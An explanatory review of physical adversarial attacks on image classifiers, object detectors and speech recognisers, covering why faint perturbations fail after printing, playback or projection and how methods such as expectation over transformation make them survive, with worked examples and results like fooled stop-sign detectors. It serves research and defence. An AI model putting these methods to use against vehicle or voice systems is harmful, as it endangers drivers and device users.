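# Stealth and survival in physical adversarial attacks: why hidden perturbations often fail once played, printed or projected

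## What is a physical adversarial attack, and what counts as stealth and as transfer?

A physical adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a sound or a scene that makes a machine-learning model misread it after a microphone or camera captures it. The change might be a faint hiss under a song that causes a speech recogniser to transcribe a command, or a pattern on a road sign that causes a car's vision system to identify it as a different sign. People nearby still hear the song and read the sign correctly.

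Research on physical adversarial attacks grew out of a finding about digital files. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered images so slightly that people could hardly see a difference, yet neural networks that had classified the originals correctly got the altered copies wrong. They named such inputs adversarial examples. More than a decade of attempted repairs has not removed the weakness. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reports it in most networks of the type long standard in image recognition.

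Those first experiments passed the altered file straight to the model. Outside the laboratory, the alteration usually has to pass through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone, or through a printer, the light and a camera, and the faintest changes often stop working on the way. An attacker can make the change stronger, but then people start to notice it. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) reported that existing targeted attacks on speech recognisers were easy for listeners to notice and did not work when played over the air. Can a single change escape people's notice and still fool a model after passing through air, paper or a lens? If these two aims conflict, is the conflict unavoidable, and how much does it protect defenders?

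### How an attacker finds the change

Let x be the original input: the pixel values of an image, say, or the samples of a recording. The perturbation δ is a list of the same length, holding the amount the attacker adds to each value. If f is the model and y the right answer, then x + δ is an adversarial example when

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The bars stand for some measure of size. One common choice is the largest change to any single value, so if pixels run from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, no pixel value may change by more than 8. Another is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In both cases ε is a rough substitute for what people can perceive. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a software collection of such attacks, notes that a larger ε makes misclassification more likely but also makes the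 perturbation easier for a person to detect.

To find δ, attackers borrow the machinery of training. A loss function J measures how wrong the model's answer is. In training, engineers compute the gradient of J, which gives the direction in which to nudge each of the model's parameters to make the loss smaller. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and computes the gradient with respect to the input instead, which shows for every pixel whether raising or lowering it would make the loss larger. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step recipe:

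δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ).

Every pixel moves by the full ε, up or down, whichever does more damage.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a simple model to explain why such small changes can have an effect. The model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have an average size of m, changing every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by ε·m·n. The shift grows with the number of inputs even though no input changes by more than ε, and an ordinary photograph has hundreds of thousands of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that real networks behave enough like this sum for the same method to work.

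Random noise has no such effect, because its ups and downs mostly cancel. Szegedy and colleagues measured the difference on handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but a classifier still got 51% of them right. Perturbations designed for a particular model, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced that model's accuracy to zero. A small perturbation is powerful because it lines up precisely with the model, so a disturbance that upsets this alignment can undo the attack while barely changing how the picture looks.

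Stronger methods take many small steps instead of one. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) searched for the quietest δ that would make DeepSpeech, an open-source speech recogniser, output a phrase they chose. They set a limit on loudness, found a perturbation that worked within it, then lowered the limit and resumed the search until they could find no further solution. One recording took about an hour on a single graphics card. This kind of search ends with a perturbation that only just works, and Carlini and Wagner report that trivial changes to the sound stopped it working.

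### What the attacker wants and knows

In security research, a threat model is the set of assumptions about an attacker's goals, knowledge and means. An untargeted attack succeeds if the attacked model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*). An untargeted attack is enough for somebody who wants to defeat automatic transcription. The untargeted attacks in *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022) degraded the transcripts of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, badly enough to rule out most practical uses. Carlini and Wagner are therefore a bit quick to dismiss untargeted attacks on speech as mostly uninteresting on the grounds that turning "test sentence" into "test sentense" gains an attacker little.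 Issuing a false command, though, requires a targeted attack.

A white-box attacker has the model's design and parameters and can compute the gradient exactly. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. The US standards agency NIST (2025) reports in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that recent black-box methods can still fool image classifiers with relatively few queries, typically under 1,000. Most of the basic experiments on physical attacks give the attacker white-box access, so a success may overstate what an outsider could do to a commercial product. A failure is informative because the attacker had every advantage except control of what happened between the file and the model.

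### The channel

Everything in that gap is the channel. If t is the transformation it applies, the model receives t(x + δ), and the attacker needs

f(t(x + δ))

to be wrong, or to equal the chosen target. Feeding a file straight to the model is the special case in which t changes nothing. For vision, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, draw the line at the camera: digital attacks alter pixels after the camera has formed the image, and physical attacks intervene before that. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, divide the channel into two stages, a manufacturing stage that turns numbers into an object or a sound and a re-sampling stage that turns the result back into numbers. They also add a variable for the conditions of the moment, which never run out. So t is really a large family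 of transformations, and the attacker gets a different member of it whenever somebody moves the phone or switches on a lamp. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) names printing, viewpoint, lighting and camera processing as the main hurdles for images.

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) made the standard comparison between adversarial images as digital files and as photographed prints. They perturbed photographs to fool the Inception image classifier, printed them on an office printer, photographed the pages with a handheld phone, and ran the cropped pictures through the classifier again. Their subtlest method built up its perturbation in many fine steps, with ε at 16 out of 255. Inception classified 1% of those images correctly as files and 60% after they were printed and photographed. Its accuracy on photographs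 of the unaltered images was only 71%, so most of the attack's effect had been lost. The cruder one-step method, with the same ε, held up much better, with 36% accuracy on both the files and the photographs.

The contrast was starker in audio. Carlini and Wagner report that their perturbed recordings worked every time as files but no longer fooled the recogniser when played over the air.

Faint perturbations can survive the channel. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), the attack accounted for the printer and camera when computing δ, and with ε between 2 and 16 it reduced the classifier's accuracy on photographed printouts to zero in many cases. The test was small (six images, 113 photographs), and the same perturbations performed poorly as files. An attack can succeed on the file or through the channel without succeeding at both.

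### Survival and cross-model transfer

A perturbation survives if it still fools the model after passing through the channel. Cross-model transfer, by contrast, means that a perturbation made against one model also fools another. For example, somebody might alter a radio advertisement so that one brand of phone transcribes it as a command. The perturbation has survived if the phone still does this when a kitchen radio plays the advertisement. It has transferred across models if a rival brand's phone makes the same mistake when given the altered file directly.

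Kurakin and colleagues measure failure to survive by the destruction rate. They take the images that the attack caused the model to misclassify, and count the share it classifies correctly again after they pass through the channel. The rate was 72% for the subtle method above and 12.5% for the crude one. In an earlier, purely digital test, Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer between models by running digits perturbed to fool one classifier through five others. The other classifiers' error rates on these digits ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair.

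The literature muddles survival under physical conditions with transfer between models. Kurakin and colleagues write of examples that "transferred to the union of the camera and Inception", and elsewhere in the same paper they use "transfer" for examples that carry over from one model to another. NIST discusses a technique for withstanding changes of angle and viewpoint under the heading of transferability. Wang and colleagues separate the two ideas, using "robustness" for holding up under environmental noise and "transferability" for working on other models. The distinction matters because someone attacking an unfamiliar device in a real room may well need both.

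### Two standards of stealth

A perturbation is imperceptible if people cannot tell the altered version from the original, as when a listener switches between two copies of a song and cannot pick out the altered one. It is inconspicuous if people can perceive it but take it for something ordinary, as when a pedestrian sees stickers on a stop sign and assumes they are vandalism.

Much of the early work aimed for the first standard, while physical attacks on vision have mostly settled for the second, which Wang and colleagues describe as "perceptible but not conspicuous". NIST's examples include printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition and black and white stickers on road signs. (Confining a strong pattern to a small area in this way is the idea behind the adversarial patch.)

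Gilmer and colleagues doubt that the stricter standard matches many real security situations. They arrange attacks by how much the situation constrains the attacker, from inputs that nobody can distinguish from a given original, through inputs that only have to look genuine, to inputs with no constraint. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past an automated copyright filter, but the viewers want to see the match and will tolerate odd cropping. A hidden command to a voice assistant comes closer to needing stealth, but they point out that it does so only if a person is present and listening and the device carries out the order without answering aloud.

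This is a good objection to requiring imperceptibility, since bystanders rarely have the original to compare against. But imperceptibility, the stricter standard, is easier to test. Researchers can play people two recordings and count how often they spot the altered one, while whether a hiss seems ordinary depends on whether people hear it from a cheap radio or in a quiet library.

### Decibels, errors and success

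Decibels express ratios on a logarithmic scale. The signal-to-noise ratio of an attack compares the original with the perturbation, and *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) gives the usual formula, which in the notation above is

SNR = 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖ / ‖δ‖).

A higher decibel value means a weaker perturbation. At 0 dB the perturbation and the original are equally strong. At 6 dB the perturbation has about half the original's amplitude, at 20 dB a tenth (and so a hundredth of its power), and at 40 dB a hundredth of the amplitude.

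Some papers, including Carlini and Wagner's, invert the ratio and give the perturbation's level relative to the original, so quiet perturbations have negative values. Carlini and Wagner also compare peak amplitudes, whereas the formula above uses the whole recording. Their perturbations averaged −31 dB, or about 3% of the original's peak amplitude, which they liken to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. The range from −45 dB (about 0.5%) to −15 dB (18%) covered 95% of their perturbations.

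None of these figures directly measures what people hear. *Dompteur* (2021), a study of defences for speech recognisers, computes the ratio over 16-millisecond slices, so that a burst of noise in a quiet passage counts for more. It still treats the result as only an approximation of the noise people perceive.

Word error rate is the smallest number of words that must be substituted, inserted or deleted to turn a transcript into a reference text, divided by the number of words in the reference. If the reference is "open the front door" and the model outputs "open a front door", the rate is one in four, or 25%. The rate can exceed 100%. If the model instead outputs an unrelated ten-word sentence, correcting it takes ten edits, so the rate is ten over four, or 250%.

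Whether a high error rate is good or bad for the attacker depends on the reference transcript. For untargeted attacks, as in the Whisper experiments, researchers compare the output with what the speaker really said, so a high rate favors the attacker. For targeted attacks, as in *Dompteur*, they compare it with the attacker's phrase, so a low rate does.

The success rate is the share of attempts in which the model gives the output the attacker wanted. A targeted attack on speech normally succeeds only if the model transcribes the whole target phrase. *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models* (2021) divides the number of recordings transcribed as the target sentence by the number tested, and Carlini and Wagner allow no misspelling or extra character. The success rate and the word error rate can therefore give very different impressions of the same attack.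 If every transcript gets one word of a ten-word target wrong, the word error rate is 10% and the success rate is zero.

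## What do air, paper and cameras do to a small perturbation?

Loudspeakers, printers and cameras distort everything that passes through them, but the original usually remains usable. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, the classifier recognised five of six unaltered photographs as files, and the same five after a laser printer and a phone camera had reproduced them. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports a word error rate of only 7.45% for ordinary speech played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded on phones. The same process can destroy a perturbation, largely because ordinary attacks tend to put their changes in fine detail, which most channels lose first.

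### A worked example with 1,000 pixels

For example, a linear model might score a 1,000-pixel image with a weighted sum, like the kind Goodfellow and colleagues used. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the weights alternate between +1.05 and −0.95. The attacker has to raise the score by 6 to change the model's answer.

The cheapest perturbation follows the signs of the weights. It raises every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowers every other pixel by ε, so that all of them push the score up:

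500 × 1.05ε + 500 × 0.95ε = 1,000ε.

A shift of 6 therefore needs ε = 0.006, or about 1.5 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale, a change that hardly anybody would see.

Now suppose the camera blurs the picture slightly, replacing both pixels in each adjacent pair with their average. Each pair contains one +ε and one −ε, so the perturbation averages to zero, however large ε is.

A constant perturbation, which raises every pixel by the same ε, passes through this blur unchanged. But now the weights work against each other:

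500 × 1.05ε − 500 × 0.95ε = 50ε.

With the blur, the attacker needs ε = 0.12, or about 31 steps out of 255, which is 20 times as much as without it. No other pattern would work with a smaller ε, because the blur always gives the two pixels in a pair the same value. Each pixel therefore has, in effect, the pair's average weight, (1.05 − 0.95)/2 = 0.05, so a thousand pixels can shift the score by at most 50ε.

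Blurring changes the photograph little because neighbouring pixels mostly have similar values. In such areas, the large positive and negative weights mostly cancel out even before the blur. An ordinary photograph's score comes largely from the slight excess of the positive weights, which the blur preserves.

If the picture shifts sideways by one pixel, every +ε in the perturbation lands on a negative weight and every −ε on a positive one, so the attack lowers the score by about 6 instead of raising it. Random noise harms the attack much less. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 per pixel, eight times the size of the perturbation, moves the score up or down by only about 1.6, because most of it cancels. An attack that would exactly reach the threshold without noise then fails half the time, but raising ε from 0.006 to about 0.009 makes it work in roughly 98% of cases.

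The factor of 20 comes from the weights chosen here, and real networks are not simple sums. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) lists sensitivity to fine detail that people barely see as one proposed explanation for adversarial examples. It also cites work showing that networks are vulnerable to coarse patterns, so a real attacker may have better options than a uniform brightening.

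### Loudspeaker, room and microphone

Small loudspeakers reproduce low frequencies weakly, and microphones and their electronics cut off high ones, so little of an audio perturbation at those frequencies gets through. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) confined its perturbations to the band from 1,000 to 4,000 Hz. Digital processing can also remove high frequencies, since a system that takes 8,000 samples a second cannot represent anything above 4,000 Hz. In *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025), resampling at that rate cut the success rate of attacks on three audio-language models to between 13.0% and 43.5%.

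The room does something more complicated. If somebody claps once, a microphone picks up the clap and then a string of echoes from the walls, table and ceiling. This is the room impulse response, h. Write h[k] for the strength of the sound that arrives k samples after the clap. Any other sound x then reaches the microphone as

(x * h)[n] = h[0]·x[n] + h[1]·x[n−1] + h[2]·x[n−2] + …

This operation is called convolution: the microphone receives many delayed and weakened copies of the sound on top of each other. Because convolution is linear,

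(x + δ) * h = x * h + δ * h.

The model never receives δ, the perturbation that the attacker so carefully fitted to it. It receives δ * h.

A single echo can badly distort an audio perturbation. Suppose sound bouncing off a table travels 17 centimetres further than the direct sound and arrives half a millisecond later. For a 1,000 Hz tone, that delay is half a cycle, so the echo partly cancels the direct sound. For a 2,000 Hz tone, it is a full cycle, so the echo reinforces the direct sound. If the echo is 80% as strong as the direct sound, the first tone drops to 20% of its original level and the second rises to 180%. This badly upsets a perturbation that relies on a precise balance between the two tones. Moving the phone a few centimetres changes the balance again, because a full wave at 4,000 Hz is less than 9 centimetres long.

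h therefore differs from room to room and, strictly, from position to position within a room. The simulator that Qin and colleagues used computes h from the room's size, the loudspeaker and microphone positions, and the reverberation time, which measures how long echoes take to die away. *Imperio* (2019) also considers the case where something blocks the direct line between loudspeaker and microphone. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) used 615 responses recorded in real places to cover some of this variety. Timing also varies, so *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) starts the sound at a random offset.

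Finally, the microphone picks up other sounds in the room. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations were on average about 31 dB quieter than the original audio. If traffic or a refrigerator is 20 dB quieter than the music, it is 11 dB louder than the perturbation, or about three and a half times its amplitude. As in the pixel example, such noise can easily defeat a perturbation that only just works, even though it doesn't erase it. Distance makes this worse, because each doubling in open air weakens the direct sound, music and perturbation alike, by 6 dB while the background noise stays the same. The obvious remedy is to turn the perturbation up, but that makes it easier to hear, and *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (Protopopov, 2026) still describes attacks that work over the air as typically audible.

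### Ink, distance and the camera

Printers can produce fewer colours than screens can show, and they get many of those slightly wrong. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) found large colour errors even in commercial 3D printing, and the errors varied from one print to the next. To account for these errors, they simulated shifts in each colour channel of up to 15% of its full range, or about 38 steps out of 255, which is more than twice the largest perturbation in Kurakin and colleagues' experiment.

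Printing does less harm to a perturbation when it shifts the colour of a whole area equally, because the differences between neighbouring pixels stay the same. It does more harm when two similar shades come out as the same mixture of ink, or when ink spreads and blurs the boundary between them. The paper also matters, and Wang and colleagues expect smooth art paper to preserve an adversarial pattern better than ordinary paper.

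Distance blurs a perturbation. If a sign is 200 camera pixels wide from 5 metres away, it is 50 pixels wide from 20 metres, so each pixel averages what was a four-by-four block of pixels, and any finer pattern disappears. From 60 degrees to one side, a flat sign appears half as wide but just as tall, so detail that varies from left to right is lost first.

Lighting, printing and the camera's electronics weaken the perturbation further. Dim light or a washed-out print reduces contrast, and a perturbation of 1.5 steps that loses half its contrast is smaller than one step, the finest difference an ordinary image file can record. The sensor adds random noise. Then the camera usually compresses the picture as a JPEG, which describes each block of eight by eight pixels as a mixture of smooth and rapidly varying patterns and typically stores the rapid ones most coarsely. People hardly notice this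 loss in a photograph, but a faint perturbation may consist almost entirely of rapid patterns.

Kurakin and colleagues tested several of these distortions separately, in software, on 1,000 images with ε at 16 out of 255. They used three attacks: the one-step method, a basic iterative method that takes many small steps away from the right answer, and an iterative method that steers towards the class the model considers least likely. Changing the brightness or contrast restored the right answer for fewer than 5% of the images from the first two attacks and fewer than 20% of those from the third. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid as many as 80% to 90% of the iterative attacks. The results for blur and brightness fit the pixel example. Noise disrupted the attacks more than the example would suggest, which suggests that finely tuned perturbations of real networks have less margin, or a more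 delicate structure, than the simple sum in that example.

### Projected light

An attacker with a projector avoids ink but meets other limits. Let A be the light already falling on one spot of a surface, P the light from the projector, and R the fraction that the surface reflects. The camera receives an amount proportional to

R × (A + P), where P cannot be negative.

So a projector can brighten a spot but not darken it. The alternating perturbation from the pixel example darkens half of its pixels. The closest a projector can come is to leave those pixels alone and brighten the others, which shifts the score by 500 × 1.05 × ε, or 525ε. The attacker then needs an ε of about 0.011, nearly double the value in that example, and the whole surface looks slightly brighter.

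Surrounding light weakens a projected pattern, because the pattern's contrast depends on the ratio of projected light to surrounding light. If the projector delivers 50 lux (a measure of the light falling on a surface) in a room lit at 500 lux, the pattern adds 10% to the brightness of the surface. In daylight of 10,000 lux, the same projector adds 0.5%. The surface also filters the pattern. Red paint reflects little blue light, so a blue detail projected onto the red part of a stop sign mostly disappears. Even so, *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes an attack that shines short-lived patterns at objects in driving scenes.

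### The first print-and-photograph experiment

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues printed and photographed images whose perturbations had not been designed to survive a camera. Nobody knew then whether such perturbations would survive. Each sheet held pairs of original and perturbed images, with QR codes in the corners that software used to straighten the photograph and crop out each image at its original size. They took the photographs with a phone in normal indoor light, pointed it roughly straight at the page, and deliberately left other conditions uncontrolled.

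They used the three attacks described above, four values of ε, and 102 images for each combination. They picked the images at random in one version, and in the other chose images where the attack on the file had already worked, with the model at least 80% confident in its wrong answer. The table gives the destruction rate, which is the share of working attacks that printing and photographing undid.

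| Attack and choice of images | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, random images | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative, random images | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class, random images | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% |
| One-step, chosen images | 49.5% | 32.4% | 14.6% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative, chosen images | 80.8% | 77.5% | 64.7% | 60.0% |
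| Least-likely class, chosen images | 93.1% | 91.9% | 88.9% | 87.5% |

In every row, the largest perturbation survived best. The attack method mattered at least as much as the perturbation's size, since the least-likely-class attack survived less well at ε = 16 than the one-step attack at ε = 2.

One-step attacks survived being photographed better on the chosen images, as one would expect of attacks that fool the model with high confidence. Iterative attacks, surprisingly, survived worse on these images. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative methods often reach high confidence through "subtle co-adaptations" between pixels, which the photograph destroys.

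This is plausible. In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so many small steps would end up in the same place as one large step. In a real network the gradient changes along the way, and each step adjusts to the exact pixel values that the previous steps produced. The result fits the model very closely on the file but depends on those values reaching the model unchanged. However, iterative attacks don't always use the whole of ε, so their perturbations may also be smaller, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from that of close fit. The numbers also call for some caution, because the one-step attack failed on about a third of the random images even as files, and its rate of 12.5% is based on roughly fifty images.

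Many attacks still worked. Some prints even fooled a phone app that ran a different model, so their perturbations both survived printing and photography and transferred between models.

A small repeat experiment in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* found the same loss. With an ordinary iterative attack at ε = 4, a different classifier got all six images wrong as files but three right after printing. Even the perturbations computed through the real printer and camera were weaker in print than a digital attack is on files. The paper gives imperfect cropping as one likely reason. Its method assumes that each pixel of the file lines up with its match in the photograph, and a one-pixel shift reversed the attack in the linear example.

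### Do distance and angle defeat printed attacks?

Kurakin and colleagues took their photographs from roughly the same position, and software corrected most of the remaining differences. A car's camera, by contrast, records a stop sign from many distances and angles. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued that no perturbation then available could fool a car from enough of them to matter. They printed perturbed stop signs on ordinary office paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which they considered equivalent to viewing a full-sized sign from a few metres away. Their main target was YOLO, an object detector, which locates and labels each object in a scene instead of giving the whole image one label. The iterative attack's destruction rate against YOLO rose from 32% at 0.5 metres to 86% at 1.5 metres.

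They also drove towards perturbed signs with a camera on the windscreen. In one run, the detector misidentified a sign as a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in all the others. A car that relied on the majority result from recent frames would have stopped.

YOLO found only 28% of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, so the comparison at that distance rests on few cases. Lu and colleagues also concede that much of their attack was directed at outputs unrelated to stop signs. Their one-step attack on a separate traffic-sign classifier gave the opposite result, with the destruction rate falling from 70% to 22% as distance increased. They attribute this to the coarser patterns that the attack on the classifier produced. If so, some patterns survive distance better than others, and an attacker who takes distance into account can look for them.

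Athalye (2017) replied within days in *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post on OpenAI's website, agreeing that ordinary perturbations are fragile. In the post's example, a classifier took a perturbed picture of a cat for a desktop computer, but magnifying the picture by a factor of 1.002 restored the right answer. In a picture 300 pixels wide, that moves the pixels at the edge by less than a third of a pixel. Athalye then computed a perturbation to work on average over many random scales (the idea behind expectation over transformation), and it fooled the classifier at all of them. Adding rotations, shifts and noise to the computation produced a picture that withstood those as well.

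Athalye and colleagues tested the method on a larger scale. They perturbed 1,000 images and put each through 1,000 random combinations of scaling, rotation of up to 22.5 degrees, shifting, noise and brightness changes. On average, the classifier output the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time. They also 3D-printed a turtle and photographed it from 100 viewpoints. The classifier classified it as a rifle in 82 of the photographs and as a turtle in two. For a baseball meant to be classified as an espresso, the attack succeeded in 59 of 100 photographs. These results show that changing the view does not defeat every printed attack, although attacks that work across a wider range of views generally require a larger perturbation.

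The sceptics' second argument concerned detectors. Another research team had made stop signs with posters and stickers that fooled a classifier from many positions. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu and colleagues (2017) ran that team's pictures and videos through two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, and both found the altered signs about as well as real ones. The classifier had received tightly cropped pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, whereas a detector has to draw its own box around the sign. It draws the box imprecisely, so the pattern's position within the box varies, which adds one more distortion to those of the channel. Lu and colleagues claimed only that there was no evidence yet of a physical pattern that could fool a detector.

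Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, found that a tiny perturbation could hide a sign from Faster R-CNN in a single digital picture. But when they halved the resolution of ten such pictures and enlarged them again, the detector found all ten signs. Perturbations computed to work across many views had to be large, and the same treatment barely weakened them. For one design, the detector found 1 of 110 signs before the treatment and 8 of 110 after it. They hypothesize that tiny perturbations work by "numerical accumulation", in which many small pixel changes add up, while a network responds to large ones as it does to any other visible pattern. Of the three designs they printed, only the most extreme had much effect. Faster R-CNN detected it 78 times out of 209, against 151 out of 205 for a real sign nearby.

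Two papers from 2018 showed that physical attacks could fool object detectors. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) used posters and stickers to hide stop signs from a detector at varying distances and angles. In *ShapeShifter* (2018), Chen, Cornelius and colleagues optimised printed stop signs over many simulated views, then drove towards one. Faster R-CNN identified the sign correctly in one of 405 video frames, classified it as a person in 190, and did not detect it in the rest. It recognised a real stop sign beside it in every frame.

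Chen and colleagues also printed a fainter version of this design and photographed both versions indoors from the same 15 positions. The detector detected a person in 87% of the photographs of the strong version and 13% of the photographs of the faint one. They used a different printer for each version, so print quality may account for part of the gap. They left the faint version out of the road test. They call their perturbations "overt", meaning that a person would probably notice something wrong with the sign but would still stop.

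## How are perturbations made to survive, and what does that cost?

An attacker can account for the distortions expected from a printer, room or camera when computing a perturbation. The standard method is expectation over transformation, which Athalye and colleagues introduced in their paper on the 3D-printed turtle. The attacker looks for a perturbation that fools the model on average over many simulated distortions, instead of on one clean file.

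### The method step by step

Let T be a range of possible channels, each with some probability, and let y* be the answer the attacker wants from the model. The attacker searches for the δ that minimises

E[ J(f(t(x + δ)), y*) + λ · d(t(x + δ), t(x)) ], with t drawn at random from T.

E is the average over the channels. J is still a loss, but it now measures how far the model's output is from the answer the attacker wants, so the attacker tries to make it small. The distance d roughly measures how different the altered version looks from the original, and λ sets how heavily that difference counts. Raising λ gives a fainter perturbation that tends to work less often.

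No computer can try every channel, so the search uses random samples:

1. Draw a channel t, for example a rotation by 12 degrees with slight darkening and some noise.
2. Apply t to the altered input, run the model on the result, and compute the loss and the penalty for visibility.
3. Work backwards through the model and through t to get the gradient, which shows how changing each value of δ would affect the total.
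4. Do the same for more channels and average the gradients.
5. Change δ slightly in the direction that lowers the average, then start again with new channels.

Step 3 requires a simulated channel that software can differentiate. This is easy for rotation, blur or a change in brightness, because each output pixel is a weighted sum of input pixels, plus a constant. Athalye and colleagues showed that the same holds for a simple rendering of a 3D object. They modified a graphics program to output which points of the object's surface pattern contribute to each pixel, and recomputed this for every pose.

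The penalty compares the two versions after the channel because people see the object, not the flat file of its surface pattern. Athalye and colleagues measured the difference in LAB, a colour space in which equal distances are roughly equally noticeable.

More samples per step make the average more accurate but take more computing. For 3D objects, Athalye and colleagues averaged over 40 poses at a time and reused up to 80% of them in the next step to reduce rendering. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which describes an attack on traffic signs, uses only four samples because the amount of computing rises in proportion to their number.

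### Why averaging favours coarse patterns

In the 1,000-pixel example, suppose the camera is equally likely to capture the picture in place or shifted sideways by one pixel. When the picture is in place, the gradient for each pixel is its weight, so the gradients are +1.05, −0.95, +1.05 and so on. After a shift, each pixel of the perturbation is multiplied by its neighbour's weight, so the gradients are −0.95, +1.05, −0.95 and so on. The average of the two gradients is +0.05 for every pixel.

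The alternating pattern cancels out in the average gradient, leaving only a small constant component. An attacker who follows this gradient raises every pixel equally and needs an ε of 0.12, the same as with the blur and 20 times what the alternating pattern needs when the picture stays in place. A better search would not help, because any alternating component that raises the score in one position lowers it by the same amount in the other.

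What an attacker gives up depends on T. If the picture shifts only one time in ten, the average gradient alternates between +0.85 and −0.75. A search for the highest average score then returns to the faint alternating pattern, which fails one time in ten. So attackers have a reason to leave distortions they can prevent out of the simulation. *Ti-Patch* (2024), an attack on software that rates video quality, omits random rotation because the attacker can choose the patch's angle, and notes that this can make the patch more effective.

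Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, derived a general version of this cancellation. If a network responds to a slightly shifted picture in nearly the same way as to the original, averaging the gradients over many shifted pictures amounts to blurring a single gradient. The blur averages out rapid changes from pixel to pixel but keeps broad ones. With shifts of up to 10 pixels in each direction, one blurred gradient replaces 441 separate ones. They wanted to help perturbations transfer between models rather than survive physical conditions, but the same arithmetic applies.

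Broad patterns are easier to see. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) reports that blurring the gradient often introduces noticeable textures. Its method therefore blurs the gradient most strongly where the picture is already rough, since extra texture matters less there.

Some cancellation comes from a weak search rather than a real conflict. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) presents a surface pattern designed to hide a car from a detector in a driving simulator. Liang, Liang and colleagues note that gradients from different viewpoints may "contradict and cancel one another". Their method starts with the viewpoint where the attack does worst, then removes from each later gradient whatever overlaps with or opposes the earlier ones. This lowered the detector's average precision, a score out of 100 that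 reflects both missed cars and false detections, from 11.75 to 8.63.

When the car is far away, its image samples only scattered points of the surface pattern, so an ordinary search updates those points and leaves the gaps between them unchanged. Liang and colleagues copied each point's update to its neighbours, which helped more than the previous fix and lowered the score to 3.45. Both fixes together lowered it to 2.16, compared with 90.17 for an unaltered car. A better search can therefore make an attack work from more viewpoints, although copying updates to neighbouring points leaves less room for fine detail.

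### The turtle and the baseball

Before printing anything, Athalye and colleagues tested their method on ten digital 3D models, including a barrel, a dog and a sofa. They altered each model once for each of 20 random target labels, then viewed each of the 200 altered objects in 100 random poses. The classifier output the attacker's label 83.4% of the time on average, compared with 96.4% in their test on flat images. The success rate also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for flat images.

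The objects needed far more distortion than the flat images, with an average LAB difference per pixel of 0.0059 compared with 0.000056, or about 100 times as much. This ratio doesn't cleanly measure how much distortion the extra viewpoints require, because the two experiments used different pictures and chose λ differently. But the flat images only had to withstand modest rotations and changes of size, while the objects had to work from every side.

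For the printed turtle and baseball, the simulation also included lighting from half to twice the normal brightness, camera noise and errors in the printed colours. The classifier gave the attacker's label in 82% of the photographs of the turtle ("rifle") and 59% of those of the baseball ("espresso"). Most of its other answers were also wrong, and many were close to the target, such as "revolver" for the turtle or "coffee" for the baseball. If any wrong answer counts as a success, the rates rise to 98% for the turtle and 90% for the baseball.

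Athalye and colleagues describe many of their altered examples as truly imperceptible but concede that others "exhibit noticeable perturbations". They expect that a more accurate printer or a more detailed model of its errors would have let them use smaller perturbations.

### Unpredictable timing in audio

The audio equivalent of the one-pixel shift is a small change in timing. A speech recogniser cuts a recording into short windows and analyses the frequencies in each. DeepSpeech starts a new window every 320 samples, or 50 times a second. An attacker cannot control where the windows start, partly because they don't know exactly when the recogniser will begin listening and partly because sound takes time to arrive. At 16,000 samples a second, moving the microphone 2.1 centimetres further away delays the sound by one sample.

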